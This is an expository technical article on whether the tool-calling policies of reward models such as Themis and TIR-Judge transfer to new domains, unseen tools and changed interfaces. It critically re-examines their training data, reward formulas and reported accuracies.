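# Transfer of learned tool-calling policies in reward models to new tasks and new tools

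## What a reward model learns when it learns to call tools

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that scores or ranks the answers of other language models. Developers use the scores to train a model towards better answers or to pick the best of several drafts. Most reward models work only from the text they are given. Since about 2023, researchers have also trained some to call tools, which means sending a request to a calculator, code interpreter or search engine and reading the result before giving a score. These models learn a way of using their tools as well as how to grade. It is much less clear whether this way of using tools transfers to other subjects, to tools absent from training, or to a familiar tool with a new interface. The model may have learned a general skill of working out when a check helps, or a habit that happens to suit its training tasks.

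### Reward models, preference pairs and judges

Training starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one of which carries the label "better", either because a person preferred it or because it passed an automatic test that the other answer failed. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, describe the ordinary design. The model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x, y)$. For a pair with better answer $y_w$ and worse answer $y_l$, training minimises

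$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the better answer scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. *ToolRM* (2025) traces the formula to Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons.

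The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, with no absolute scale, and recommends testing it on comparisons absent from training. The usual measure is verdict accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled "better", and guessing would get 50%.

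A judge, also called a "generative reward model", is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, where the judge scores one answer, from pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two, and listwise judging, where it picks the best of a longer list.

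Reasoning in text has limits that more reasoning does not remove. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) describes cases where the evidence is missing from what the judge reads. The missing evidence may be the state of the world, such as whether a piece of code runs or what a web page currently shows, or a fact the judge doesn't know, such as a drug's current prescribing information. A judge can also have all the evidence and still get the answer wrong, because language models are bad at long arithmetic and counting. Tools can help in all of these cases.

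### One judging episode

Xu and colleagues give an example episode from TIR-Judge, their judge with a Python interpreter. The judge must choose between two answers to a prompt that asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, written in English, entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The episode follows the same stages that Li and colleagues described for Themis, their earlier reward model with seven tools.

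1. **Thought.** The judge writes that it will check whether both answers are in capitals and count the O's in each.
2. **Call.** It writes a short program that counts the letter and compares each answer with an upper-case copy of itself.
3. **Result.** The interpreter runs the program, and the output joins the text that the judge reads: 58 O's in answer A and 60 in answer B, all capitals in A, some lower case in B.
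4. **Further reasoning.** The judge can now weigh the result, or write another program. Here the printed transcript goes straight on, since the output leaves only one answer that meets both conditions.
5. **Verdict.** Answer A, which is correct.

Qwen3-8B, the model from which Xu and colleagues built this judge, judged the same pair without calling tools. It counted 23 O's in A and 20 in B, concluded that both answers failed, and chose B on the grounds that B had more O's.

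You et al. describe the loop in general form. At each step $t$, the judge has a state $s_t$, which holds the prompt, the answers and everything found so far. A policy $\pi$ selects an action $a_t$ based on that state, and the tool returns an observation $o_t$, which is added to the next state. When the loop ends, the judge turns the final state into a verdict. The calling policy is the part of $\pi$ that decides whether to call a tool, which one, with what arguments, and when to stop. Verdict accuracy reflects the calling policy only indirectly, since a judge can make the right call and then misread the output.

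### Two ways to train a calling policy

One way to teach a judge to call tools is imitation, in which developers collect transcripts of episodes that contain tool calls and train the judge to reproduce them word by word. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reasoning and the calls while people ran the tools, then threw out transcripts with invalid formats, failed calls or more than three steps. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a judge by imitation alone. Their teacher, the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the two answers of each preference pair in separate episodes, without access to the label, and they kept the pair only if the answer labelled better scored higher. Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 passed, and the teacher ran a program in 58.9% of the resulting transcripts. This filter checks the verdict but not whether the program contributed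 to it, so the student learns to copy calls that had no effect on the verdict along with the useful ones.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs no recorded calls. The judge makes several attempts at the same item, each attempt earns a reward if its verdict matches the label, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Xu and colleagues used eight attempts per item. A correct verdict earned 1, or 0.1 if the code had errors, if there were more than three calls, or if the output broke the format rules. A wrong verdict earned nothing. They also trained a variant that imitated about 10,000 transcripts from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Here too the credit is coarse, because a reward for the whole episode gives every call in it the same credit. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training solvers (models that answer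 tasks themselves) this way reinforces wasteful calls along with the ones that solved the problem.

### The rule a general policy would follow

A judge with a general skill would call a tool when the call is worth more than it costs. Let $p_0$ be the judge's chance of a correct verdict on items like this one without the tool, $p_1$ its chance with the tool, $V$ the value of a correct verdict and $c$ the cost of the call, in the same units as $V$. Then the rule is to call when

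$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > c.$$

This is an old idea. *ToolGate* (2026), which studies models that call image tools, treats the decision to call a tool as a value-of-information problem, citing Howard (1966). *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) bases a framework for solvers on the same comparison of gain and cost.

In an invented example, a judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 0.05 for each tool call. On long sums, a calculator raises its accuracy from 60% to 95%. The expected gain of 0.35 exceeds the penalty, so the judge should call. On requests for personal advice, a call raises accuracy only from 70% to 71%, and the gain of 0.01 is too small to justify it. If a correct verdict on advice earned 10 instead, the gain would be 0.10 and the judge should call.

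The gain cannot exceed $1 - p_0$, the judge's room for improvement. On a sum that the judge gets right 98% of the time, even a perfect calculator adds at most 0.02, so a call with a penalty of 0.05 is not worth making. Wu and colleagues state the same bound for solvers and call the room for improvement "need".

A tool's effect on accuracy can also be negative. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 500 requests to describe people and things, once without web search and once with a compulsory search. Search made 32% of the answers less accurate among the 150 items on which the model already did well alone, and improved 44% among the other 350. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had trouble with a much simpler tool, a calculator. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, it called the calculator 97% of the time and scored 0.02 out of 1, but scored 0.14 when its calls were capped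 at 20% of the items. $p_1$ therefore has to include the judge's own mistakes in using the tool.

A judge cannot look up $p_0$ and $p_1$ for an item. As *ToolGate* points out, an episode shows only the outcome with the call or the outcome without it. A policy that follows the rule therefore has to estimate both chances from experience with similar items. The judge's weakness, $p_0$, depends only on the judge and the task, while the benefit, $p_1$, also depends on what the tool will return. Wu and colleagues found the first much easier to estimate. They trained small classifiers on the internal activations of six open solvers, and these generally predicted whether a model needed help better than the model's own answer to that question did. Classifiers that predicted whether a call would help were unreliable, and a description of the tool did not consistently improve them. If the same holds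 for judges, the part of a good calling policy that estimates $p_0$ should transfer more easily than the part that estimates $p_1$.

### A habit that earns the same reward

A judge may instead learn a much cruder rule, such as running the calculator whenever the prompt contains numbers, without estimating its own chance of error. You et al. describe hand-built judges that work roughly this way, using fixed rules to send a case to search, code or a solver based on its domain tag or answer type. They contrast these with judges that reason in text by default and call a tool only when the evidence so far is too weak. A trained judge could behave like either kind, but its rule isn't written down.

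Suppose training consists of long sums and requests for advice in equal parts, with the invented accuracies from above, and suppose that the sums contain numbers and the advice requests do not. The average payoff per item, after the cost of calls, is then:

| Calling policy | Long sums | Advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-gain rule | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "Numbers, so run the calculator" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
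| Always call | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Never call | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

When the domain alone determines whether a call helps, the expected-gain rule and the habit make the same calls on every training item, so they reach the same verdicts and earn the same reward. Training on that reward discourages always calling and never calling, but it doesn't favor the rule over the habit. Imitation doesn't either, because a teacher following either one would write the same transcripts.

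The habit and the expected-gain rule disagree on items like these (the accuracies are again invented). The prompt "What is 7 + 5?" contains numbers, so the habit triggers a call. The judge is right 99% of the time with or without the calculator, so the call adds no accuracy and incurs a penalty of 0.05. The prompt "On what day of the week did the Bastille fall?" contains no numbers and reads as history. Most judges will recall the date, 14 July 1789, but working out that it was a Tuesday requires counting days and dividing by seven. Say the judge is right 55% of the time without a calculator and 95% with one. The expected-gain rule makes the call and scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the habit makes no call and scores 0.55.

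A real training set will contain a few trivial sums by accident, but they only weakly discourage the habit of calling a tool for every sum. If one item in fifty is a trivial sum, the habit loses 0.05 on each of those and 0.001 on average. Developers who mix domains, as Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did, hope to teach the judge when a tool is worth using. Mixing domains does teach the judge to treat one domain differently from another. To learn the difference between hard and easy sums, it needs to train on both, with a reward that depends on whether the tool was needed.

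The reward Xu and colleagues used to train TIR-Judge only partly reflected whether an item needed a tool. To discourage needless calls, they gave full credit on safety and general-helpfulness prompts only to episodes with no calls, so a correct verdict after a call earned 0.1. On mathematics prompts, up to three calls that ran without error did not reduce the reward. The penalty for a call thus depended on the kind of prompt and hardly at all on the item. A helpfulness prompt containing the Bastille question would have earned 0.55 on average without the calculator and less than 0.10 with it. This is a reason to suspect that TIR-Judge learned a habit of calling tools by domain, but it is far from showing that it did.

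Liu and Wang's judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, and runs code for those that a program can verify from the answer's text, such as a word limit or a forbidden term. Deciding for each criterion is better than relying on a domain tag, since a single prompt can contain some criteria that code can check and others that it can't. But the decision still depends on whether code *can* check a criterion, rather than whether the judge needs it to. For example, the judge doesn't need code to see that a five-word answer meets a 200-word limit.

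The crude pattern arises easily in solvers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that current agents tend to call tools even when the model could answer directly. Wu and colleagues saw several models call the calculator on nearly every multiplication problem in their synthetic sets, including problems those models could do unaided. Calls carried no penalty, so many of the extra ones did little harm, and they are weak evidence of a bad rule. Their classifiers also suggest that a better rule could be learned. If a model's activations already carry a usable signal of when it needs help, training could tie calls to that signal instead of to the digits in the prompt. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two training uses, and the cleanest ones compare the same judge on the same items with calls forced and with calls forbidden.

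### Three kinds of shift

"Generalisation" covers at least three different tests here, and results from one say little about the others.

In a **domain shift**, the tools stay the same but the kind of task is absent from training. For example, a reward model that learned to use a code interpreter on mathematics and programming must grade factual answers or open dialogue with the same interpreter. This mainly tests the model's decision about whether to call the interpreter.

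An **unseen tool** is one that was absent from training, so the judge has only a description of it at test time. Fang and colleagues give the example of a solver that has learned to search for products in a shopping application and then has to search for songs in a music application. They found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, a solver's internal representations of its calls grouped by application, with searches in different applications far apart. This is roughly what we would expect if the solver had learned a habit tied to domains. Their unseen tools also come from applications that were absent from training, so a drop in success on them could come from the new tool or from the new domain.

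An **interface change** alters a tool's name, argument format, description or output format, but not what the tool does or when a check helps. For example, a calculator that used to accept "17*23" might now require an operator and a list of two numbers.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. Consider a judge that follows the expected-gain rule but has memorized a single argument format. When it is moved from sums to history, it calls the calculator on the Bastille question and not on the easy questions. If the calculator's format then changes, it still calls on the right items, but it sends the old string and gets an error each time. Its call rate (the share of items on which it makes at least one call) looks perfect while its verdict accuracy falls. A judge with the numbers habit could instead read the argument format from the tool description each time. It could then still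 use a renamed or reformatted calculator, but it would keep calling it for 7 + 5.

Judges have more trouble deciding when to call an unseen tool. Even a judge that estimates its own weakness well has to guess from a few lines of description what the tool will return, and Wu and colleagues' classifiers failed at this half of the estimate. Such a judge might rightly call a new search engine when it is unsure of an answer, but call it just as readily on questions that no search could settle.

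## Themis: seven tools, then ordinary dialogue

Themis, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, was one of the first reward models to call tools. Its scores are now mostly of historical interest because it was built on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters that is weak by 2026 standards. It is still worth studying because Vicuna was trained on ordinary chat, with little or no training in calling tools, so Themis learned nearly all of its tool use from one data set. Li and colleagues describe that data set in enough detail for a reader to work out what it could have taught.

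### One loss for scores and calls

Themis judges one answer at a time, and a final layer turns the whole transcript of the episode into a score. Li and colleagues trained the writing and the scoring together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}(t)} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{result}(t)}\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}\right).$$

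The first term is the usual loss on the difference between the scores of the better and the worse answer. The other terms measure how badly the model predicts the next word of a recorded transcript with $T$ calls. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}(t)}$ covers the thought and the call at step $t$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{result}(t)}$ covers the text the tool returned, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$ covers the closing explanation. The weight $\alpha$ was 1, and setting it to 0 would give an ordinary reward model. The weights $\beta$ and $\omega$ are either 0 or 1, so that the developers could leave a term out and see what changed.

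Nothing in this loss charges for a call, so Themis would learn any needless calls in the transcripts too.

### What the training data contained

The transcripts come from TARA, a data set of 13,604 training and 1,469 test preference pairs. Li and colleagues built it one tool at a time, choosing a suitable source of questions for each. The table gives verdict accuracy in percent. "No tools" is Vicuna-7B trained as an ordinary reward model on the whole training set, "one tool" is a separate Themis for each row, and "all tools" is a single Themis trained on everything.

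| Items built for | Source of questions | Training items | Test items | No tools | Themis, one tool | Themis, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | School word problems | 877 | 154 | 94.16 | 98.70 | 98.05 |
| Code interpreter | Short programming tasks | 486 | 189 | 88.36 | 99.47 | 99.47 |
| Translator | Questions in seven languages | 1,682 | 300 | 33.67 | 88.40 | 90.91 |
| Google Search | Open questions with long answers | 3,932 | 134 | 72.39 | 76.12 | 64.92 |
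| Wikipedia search | Real queries to Google | 5,399 | 284 | 92.61 | 95.07 | 93.31 |
| Calendar | Templates | 320 | 106 | 83.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Weather | Templates | 476 | 158 | 83.54 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Calendar, then weather | Templates | 432 | 144 | 81.25 | 99.31 | 99.31 |
| All items | | 13,604 | 1,469 | 75.63 | 93.31 for all tools; 94.23 for one tool | 93.31 |

Li and colleagues print 166 calendar items in the test set, but only 106 agrees with their total and their averages.

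The paper's headline result is that Themis with all tools beats the model without tools by 17.7 points, or about 260 test pairs. Two thirds of that lead comes from the translator items. The model without tools picked the better answer on only 101 of those 300 pairs, when random guessing would get about 150, although it had trained on 1,682 pairs of the same kind. Something in those pairs misled it. If it had guessed at random on the translator items, the overall lead would be about 14 points.

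The perfect scores on weather are less impressive than they look, because the labels came from the same tool that Themis calls. The developers filled in question templates, such as one about the humidity in a given city on a given date. They took the correct answer from the weather tool and altered it to make the wrong one. The scores show that Themis learned to put a city and a date into a request and match the reply against an answer, which is a real skill for a model that started without it. They cannot show whether it can judge when a check is worthwhile, since checking settles every item.

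The calculator barely helped on the calculator items. In the one-tool setting, where each model trained only on the items for its own tool, the reward model without tools got 151 of the 154 calculator pairs right and Themis got 152. GPT-4 had written the wrong answers. Li and colleagues matched their punctuation, spacing and sentence structure to the correct ones, but the model without tools could probably still recognize them by some other trace. The expected-gain rule justifies a call for so small a gain only if calls use almost no resources, yet the training data taught Themis to call the calculator on such problems every time.

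The calculator calls were also unusually easy to write. The word problems come from GSM-8K, whose answers mark every calculation in double angle brackets. In one example, the answer gives 60 − (2 × 12) as 34. Themis copied all six bracketed calculations into its call, and the calculator marked this one as wrong. Ordinary answers don't have these brackets, so a judge that had learned to copy from them would need another way to fill in the call. Li and colleagues do not test Themis on word problems without the brackets.

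### No transcript without a call

Li and colleagues write that they taught Themis when to call a tool by mixing data that involves tools with data that does not, but their account of TARA contradicts this. They filtered out any transcript that lacked a relevant function call. The training items in the table's eight rows add up to 13,604, the size of the whole training set, so the set has no items without a tool.

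So the call rate in the data was at or near 100%, and the policy that best fits such data is to always call a tool. The model still had to learn which tool to use, but it could infer this from the kind of question. Questions about dates needed the calendar, and questions in another language needed the translator. A judge could learn to sort questions into eight types and call the matching tool without ever estimating its own chance of error.

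Some training items did break the pattern, but they were meant to teach Themis how to respond when a tool fails. Li and colleagues blanked out 1% of tool results at random and added transcripts in which a tool failed. In one example, a Wikipedia search returns an error and Themis falls back on its own knowledge. To learn when not to call a tool, Themis would have needed items on which the teacher decided that the question needed no check and went straight to the score.

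Li and colleagues counted Themis's tool calls on TARA as training went on. The total rose and then fell, while the number of incorrect calls fell steadily. They take this as evidence that Themis learned to call tools effectively, which seems right for the form of the calls. But they plot the counts against the number of calls in TARA, so the counts measure agreement with the teacher, GPT-4. A needless call that GPT-4 also made would count as correct.

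They also found that Themis called Google Search more than its other tools, and they compare this to people's habit of turning to a search engine. But search did not improve the verdicts of the Themis with all tools. The two kinds of search items make up 69% of the training data. On the 418 test items of these kinds, this model got 352 right, while the reward model without tools, trained on the same mix, got 360. The separate one-tool models did beat their counterparts without tools, with 372 right against about 352.

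### One tool or seven

Themis with all tools did about as well as the separate models on most rows of the table. The exception is Google Search, where accuracy fell from 76.12% to 64.92% (from 102 to 87 of 134 pairs). With so few pairs, the true drop could be anywhere from about zero to 22 points.

Li and colleagues blame the data, saying the Google items are hard to learn because they come from varied sources, Reddit in particular, and overlap in subject with other items. But the model without tools saw the same mixture, and its accuracy on these items rose from 65.13% to 72.39%, so the mixture alone did not make the answers harder to rank. Only Themis had to pick a tool, and it may have confused Google search with Wikipedia search, which serve nearly the same kind of question. A count of which tool it called on which items would settle this, but Li and colleagues do not give one. Even if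 Themis did confuse them, that would not show whether it had learned a habit or a general skill, because an excellent judge could also find it hard to choose between two search engines.

Li and colleagues could have made a much more informative comparison. They had eight models, each trained on one kind of item, and eight sets of test items, but of the 64 possible pairings they report only the eight in which a model is tested on the kind of item it was trained on. Testing the Google model on the Wikipedia questions with its own search engine would have shown whether it could use the same tool on a similar kind of question. Counting the calculator model's calls on the weather questions would have shown whether it still used the calculator when the calculator could not help.

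None of these pairings would have tested Themis on an unseen tool. In Li and colleagues' formula for the calling policy, the next call depends on the question, the answer and the steps so far, but not on descriptions of the tools. Themis learned each tool's name and argument format through thousands of repetitions in training, and its input had no place for a developer to describe an eighth tool or a changed format.

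### 120 pairs of dialogue

The test closest to a domain shift used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. Li and colleagues tested the models on a small sample of these pairs, first straight after training on TARA and then after further training on 500 dialogue pairs. The numbers of pairs in brackets are calculated from the percentages they report.

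| Model | After TARA only | After 500 dialogue pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, no tools | 51.66% (62) | 52.50% (63) |
| Vicuna-7B, no tools | 35.78% (43) | 65.83% (79) |
| Themis | 55.00% (66) | 70.00% (84) |
| Themis, trained without the tool-result loss | 55.83% (67) | 71.67% (86) |

BERT-Large is an older and much smaller language model. The paper's text gives the sample size as 150 pairs, but 55.00% of 150 is 82.5 pairs. Every percentage except 35.78% fits a sample of 120 to within rounding, and that one is off by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

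The size of the sample matters because the results are close to chance. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ pairs right, then a rough 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For Themis, with $p = 0.55$, the interval runs from 46% to 64% if $n = 120$ and from 47% to 63% if $n = 150$. Both intervals include 50%, so Themis may have done no better than chance. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 400 pairs, and far more were available. One edition of HH-RLHF that Li and colleagues list has 5,100 test pairs.

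The Themis paper concludes from these figures that Themis consistently beats the ordinary reward models, especially the one built on Vicuna. Themis leads BERT by only four pairs. It leads Vicuna by 19 points, but Vicuna was wrong on nearly two thirds of the pairs, which is too many to be chance. Vicuna had learned a preference from TARA that ran against the labels on dialogue, and reversing its verdicts would have given an accuracy of about 64%, higher than that of Themis. One guess at the cause is that the better answer in TARA is usually the one that supplies the right fact, whereas people who label conversations for harmlessness may prefer a reply that declines to help. Themis avoided Vicuna's problem, which could be due to the tools, the practice in writing out reasons, or both.

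After training on the 500 pairs of dialogue, Themis was ahead of Vicuna by five pairs out of 120. If the results are treated as two independent samples, the confidence interval for this 4-point gap runs from about −8 to 16. The extra training improved Vicuna's score by 36 pairs and Themis's by 18. It also meant that the test hardly measured transfer, since both models had now trained on the same kind of conversation. Li and colleagues do not say whether the 500 pairs included tool transcripts. If they did not, the extra training may have taught Themis to score dialogue without calling tools.

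A variant of Themis trained without the tool-result loss learned to write calls and rationales but not to predict the text of tool results. It did slightly better on dialogue, by one pair in one comparison and two in the other. On TARA, the same change lowered overall accuracy by 2.4 points. Most of that drop came from items that need a calendar call followed by a weather call, where accuracy fell from 99.31% to 73.51%. Practice in predicting tool results therefore seems to help when one call has to build on another, but it made no visible difference on dialogue. This may be because chained calls don't come up in ordinary conversation, or because Themis's calls contributed nothing to its verdicts there.

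Choosing between such explanations requires knowing how often Themis called a tool on the dialogue pairs, but Li and colleagues count calls only on TARA. Their slides for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR list this test under the expectation that Themis will call tools adaptively. The accuracy alone cannot show whether it did. A judge that searched Google for every reply and found nothing useful might score 55%, and so might a judge that never called a tool. The training data makes the first more likely, because many of TARA's Google items are open questions from Reddit with long answers, and these items resemble chat more than anything else in TARA does.

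In a larger experiment in the appendix, Li and colleagues did include dialogue in the training, combining TARA with 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs and 13,700 pairs from a set of long answers to open questions. Themis then scored 77.59% on HH-RLHF, against 72.34% for the Vicuna reward model without tools. RAFT, also without tools, reached 79.52% after training on about twice as many dialogue pairs, so high accuracy on this data does not require tools. If the added pairs came without transcripts, this version of Themis may have trained on many examples without tool calls. It would be the version to examine for signs that it had learned when not to call tools, but again the only published result is its accuracy.

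### Factual questions and altered results

Li and colleagues also tested Themis on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Themis scored each possible answer separately, and the highest-scoring one counted as its choice. It chose correctly on 36.8% of the questions, against 30.7% for the Vicuna reward model without tools. If both models answered all 817, the gap is about 50 questions, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.7 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the dialogue test. On a set of trick questions built on puns and faulty logic, translated from Chinese, Themis scored 73.3% and the model without tools 68.0%.

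In the published examples, Themis does use its search tools on TruthfulQA. Asked what the aircraft trails in the sky consist of, it searched Google for the full question, then Wikipedia for a few words from it, and gave the highest score to water vapour. But TruthfulQA resembles Themis's training data, TARA, which consists mostly of factual questions that call for a search. A habit of searching whenever a question looks factual would therefore carry over without any judgement about when to search. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the searches, because Themis had also trained on thousands of explanations written by GPT-4, which may have improved its ability to recognise true answers. Running the same Themis with its search tools switched off would have separated the two effects.

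A search can also confirm facts that don't answer the question. In another example, the user asks why people still vouch for supply-side economics, and the answer mostly explains what supply-side economics is. Themis searched for a definition of the term, found nearly the same words in the result, and scored the answer 38.81, far above the scores from the models without tools. Li and colleagues present this as a success. The search did confirm the definition, but no search result could show whether the answer had addressed the user's question. One would expect this from a judge that checks whatever its tool can check.

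In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested how Themis uses a tool's result by changing the result for items it had judged correctly. For a question about the weather in New York, they replaced "Sunny" with "Raining", which made the formerly correct answer wrong. Accuracy fell only marginally, though they do not report by how much. They conclude that Themis's verdicts follow the tool's results, which makes sense only if they measured accuracy against the changed labels.

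A tool call is worth making only if the verdict depends on the result, and on these items it evidently did. The experiment doesn't show whether Themis made the right calls, because it used only items on which Themis had already called a tool and reached the correct verdict. It is also in some tension with the paper's claim that writing a rationale lets Themis reflect on a tool's result instead of simply accepting it. Accepting a weather tool's result is sensible, but if a search engine returned a misleading page, accepting it would carry the error into the score.

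### When the answer is itself a tool call

FC-RewardBench, a later benchmark introduced in *ToolRM*, would be a useful further test of Themis. It tests how well reward models judge tool calls that other models wrote. Each of its 1,500 items has a user's request, a list of available functions, a correct call and an incorrect one. Many of the errors are small. In 650 items a parameter has the wrong value, such as 5 players where the user asked for 6, and in 403 the call names the wrong function.

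Themis's ability to call tools may not make it good at judging tool calls. It learned from questions and answers in words, and its training inputs were at most 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while a list of function specifications can easily take up most of that. *ToolRM* reports that reward models trained on text answers generally did worse on this benchmark than large language models that simply compared the two calls, all of which exceeded 80%. A poor score for Themis would therefore be weak evidence about its own use of tools, and a good score would mainly show that it could read a specification.

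Measuring how often Themis calls its own tools on these items would help test its calling policy. The request and the list of functions contain everything needed for the verdict. A web search or weather lookup can't establish whether the user wanted five players or six, so the expected gain from a call is close to zero on almost every item. A judge with a general sense of when a check helps would make hardly any calls. If Themis kept searching Google, that would point strongly to a habit. Li and colleagues released the trained model, so anyone could run this test.

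## TIR-Judge: one code interpreter across many kinds of task

TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, trained on thousands of questions where calling a tool lowered its reward, whereas Themis trained only on questions that needed a tool. TIR-Judge has a single tool, a Python interpreter, which works the same way in training and testing, so its results provide no evidence about unseen tools or interface changes. They are relevant to domain shift because the benchmarks cover mathematics, code, instructions, factual questions, conversation and safety.

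The judges are the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Xu and colleagues did not use Qwen3's optional mode for reasoning at length before answering.

### What the judges trained on

| Kind of task | Sources | Training items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH, DAPO-Math, s1 | 8,036 | 30% |
| Code | UltraInteract, CodeRM | 6,472 | 25% |
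| Other reasoning | WebInstruct, Loong | 3,590 | 14% |
| Instructions that a program can check | Tulu 3 | 3,263 | 12% |
| General helpfulness | HelpSteer3 | 4,000 | 15% |
| Safety | Safe-RLHF | 1,000 | 4% |
| Total | | 26,361 | 100% |

Xu and colleagues labeled much of this data automatically, without a person choosing the better answer. They had four open models answer the prompts. On mathematics and other reasoning, they compared each final answer with a known solution. On the Tulu 3 prompts, which set requirements such as a word count, they used a short program to test whether the answer met them. A judge that writes the same program will therefore recover the label every time, much as Themis could by looking up the weather, so code is nearly always worth running on these 3,263 items.

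The two versions of TIR-Judge learned to call the interpreter in different ways. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitated about 10,000 transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, then trained with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher and started with reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues then sampled four attempts per prompt, kept one good transcript from each four, trained a fresh copy of Qwen3 to imitate those transcripts, and ran reinforcement learning again. They repeated this cycle twice.

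In both versions they left the interpreter's output out of the training loss so that the judge would not memorise it. Li and colleagues had instead trained Themis to predict what its tools would return.

### What the reward left to the judge

Written as a formula, the reward for one attempt is

$$R = R_c\,\big(0.1 + 0.9\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big),$$

where $R_c$ stands for a correct verdict, $R_t$ for error-free code within the limit of three calls, and $R_f$ for the right format. Each is 1 or 0, and the last factor is 1 only if both of its conditions hold. The no-call rule for helpfulness and safety prompts is part of $R_f$.

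Let $p_0$ again be the judge's chance of a correct verdict without the tool, and $p_1$ its chance with it. On a helpfulness prompt, the expected reward is $p_0$ for judging in text and $0.1\,p_1$ for calling the tool, so calling gives a higher reward only if it makes the judge more than ten times as likely to be right. That is impossible when the judge compares two answers, because even guessing gives $p_0 = 0.5$. The reward Xu and colleagues chose therefore settles whether to call the tool on these 5,000 items, about a fifth of the training set.

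On the other 21,361 items, the judge's expected reward is $p_0$ without a call and $p_1(1 - 0.9e)$ with one, where $e$ is the chance that some of its code fails, assuming that code fails as often on correct verdicts as on wrong ones. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $e = 0.05$, the risk of failed code lowers the expected reward by about 0.04. This is the only penalty for a call, and it shrinks as the judge's code improves, so the judge could run code on every mathematics, programming and instruction prompt with very little penalty.

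The reinforcement learning setup weakened these rewards further. The judge made eight attempts at each item, and the update skipped any item on which all eight verdicts were right or all eight were wrong. If the judge got an easy sum right every time, it learned nothing from that sum, however often it ran code. Needless calls would show up on easy items, so the reward could hardly teach the judge to avoid such calls. The filter also weakened the no-call rule, since a helpfulness prompt that the judge always got right produced no penalty for calling the interpreter.

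When the eight verdicts did differ, the rule could discourage a correct verdict reached after a call almost as strongly as a wrong one. Suppose that on a helpfulness prompt four attempts are right without a call, two are right after a call, and two are wrong. Their rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0 respectively, and the mean over all eight attempts is 0.525. The update pushes each attempt up or down according to its distance from that mean. A correct verdict after a call is 0.425 below the mean, and a wrong one is 0.525 below.

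TIR-Judge-Zero also received a signal that depended on the item. Between rounds, Xu and colleagues sampled four attempts per item and kept the correct one with the fewest calls, breaking ties by length. This is the only part of the training that favors skipping the tool on an easy sum while still allowing it on a hard one, but the signal is noisy. If the judge runs code in half its attempts, and code raises its accuracy on a hard item from 50% to 95%, the kept transcript will contain no call about 69% of the time, because one of the four attempts will often have guessed right without code. On an easy item, where the judge is right 95% of the time either way, the figure is about 92%. The judge then imitates these transcripts, which favor skipping code on every item and only somewhat more on the easy ones. The next round of reinforcement learning would have to restore the useful calls.

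### Prompts that mention Python and prompts that do not

The paper's appendix contains six prompt templates. Three offer Python, one each for judging one answer, two answers and several answers, and the other three do not mention it. Xu and colleagues do not say which templates they used for which training items or test sets.

All three templates without Python ask whether the answer follows the instruction "while being harmless", and none of the templates with Python do. Xu and colleagues may have written the versions without Python for safety and helpfulness prompts, which would explain the wording. But they also needed templates without Python for the control judge, described below, which they trained with code switched off. One of the three templates is for longer lists of answers, and none of the helpfulness or safety training items came in that format, so that template must have been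 for the control, a test set, or both.

If the helpfulness and safety items came without an offer of Python, TIR-Judge only had to learn not to write code when the prompt didn't mention it. A low call rate on chat benchmarks with the same template would then not show that it can decide when code is useful. The no-call rule in the reward is a reason to doubt that these items left out the offer, because the rule would then have had little effect. If every item came with an offer of Python, the judge had to recognise helpfulness and safety prompts by their content, which is harder but still only requires sorting prompts by domain.

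Even the templates with Python indicate when to use it, listing code as especially helpful for checking capital letters, counting words or keywords, verifying calculation steps, and running test cases on programs. These uses match the instruction, mathematics and code items in the training set. The list was not enough by itself, since Qwen3-8B did no better on average when Xu and colleagues gave it the interpreter without any training. But training could teach a judge to follow the list without teaching it to notice when it is likely to be wrong.

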